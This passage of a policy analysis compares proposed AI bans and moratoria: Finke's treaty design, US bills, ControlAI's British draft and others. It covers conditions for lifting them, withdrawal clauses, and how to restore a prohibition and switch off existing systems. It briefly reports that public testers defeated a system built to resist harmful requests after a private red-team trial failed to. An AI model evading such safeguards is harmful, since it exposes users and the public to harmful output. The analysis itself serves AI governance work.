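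Countries might also disagree with the council's answer, perhaps because they worry more about mass unemployment than about rogue AI, or accept more risk than the experts did. Finke thinks governments would see a binding answer as a loss of sovereignty and so be less willing to join. The experts could instead judge whether researchers had solved specific problems, such as proving mathematically that an AI system meets certain safety requirements, or explaining its outputs through an exhaustive list of the concepts it uses.

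Specific tests can still give the wrong answer. Finke describes a trial of a system designed to resist harmful requests. Testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking it, and nobody got harmful output on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that had relaxed its limits after the private trial would have relied on a result that didn't hold up under wider testing.

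### Finke's recommendation

Nobody can yet specify good conditions for relaxing restrictions on AI, so Finke recommends settling them later. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised to do research and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would impose the AI restrictions themselves at once, however, because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion did.

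The agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the countries could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any country could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, and signatories would want time to stay ahead of an outsider who started building one.

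Requiring countries to agree on the conditions later is sensible because it prevents the new organisation from imposing a standard that is far too strict or too lax. The expiry date is harder to defend. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a country that wants the ban to end can reject every proposal until the restrictions lapse, even if nobody has judged whether lifting them is safe. Finke suggests letting a subset of the countries approve the next phase, which would reduce the power of a single holdout. For an irreversible decision, though, it would be safer to keep the restrictions in place when countries disagree.

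The withdrawal clause creates a similar danger. If one country gave notice and started a training run above the limit four months later, the others would have a strong reason to follow, and the ban could collapse in months even if no scientist had changed their mind. Finke would drop the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, but without it some countries might refuse to join.

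### How a prohibition could return

The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What ends the restriction | Who decides | How long evidence must last | Partial relaxation | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, ban on superintelligence | Repeal | Congress and the president | No evidence required | None | New law |
| Sanders and Casar, pause on advanced AI | A working agency with rules and a review process | The new agency | No period given | Approval model by model | Agency can refuse later models |
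| U.S. Senate moratorium bill | Listed laws and an express termination | Congress and the president | No evidence required | None | New law |
| ControlAI's British draft | Repeal | Parliament | No evidence required | Separate controls on precursors | New law |
| Scher and colleagues | Consensus on alignment methods and other conditions | Executive Council governs the agreement | Consensus must be "established" | Higher training limits | Lower training limits |
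| Finke | Agreed conditions, or expiry | The member countries | No period given | Training limit rises in steps | None described |

Apart from the word "established", nothing in the table requires agreement to last from one survey to the next.

A restored ban also has to cover systems that already exist. If it prohibits only development, as the Statement would, a company that has already trained a superintelligent system could legally keep running it. The British draft covers "operation" and the American Act covers possession, so restoring either would make it illegal to keep the system in use. The American Act also provides for supervised destruction, though this would work only if people were still able to destroy the system.

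The export section of the U.S. Senate moratorium bill offers a better model for restoring a prohibition. It would bar American companies from supplying AI computing hardware to any country that does not "have in effect" laws comparable to those on the bill's list. If a country passed such laws, exports could begin, and if it later repealed them, the export ban would apply again without another vote in Congress. The moratorium itself would end with the passage of a law, and a later change of circumstances would not bring it back.

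Drafters could write a consensus condition in the same way. The law could permit operation only while scientists still agree, rather than lifting the ban once they do, and a failed survey would automatically suspend permission. To stop one bad survey from closing a safe system, the law could require a prompt second survey, with the system paused in the meantime. Automatic suspension would avoid the delay of passing a new law, but people would still have to switch the system off. Similarly, the export rule would stop further shipments to a country that repealed its laws, but the country would keep the chips it had already bought.
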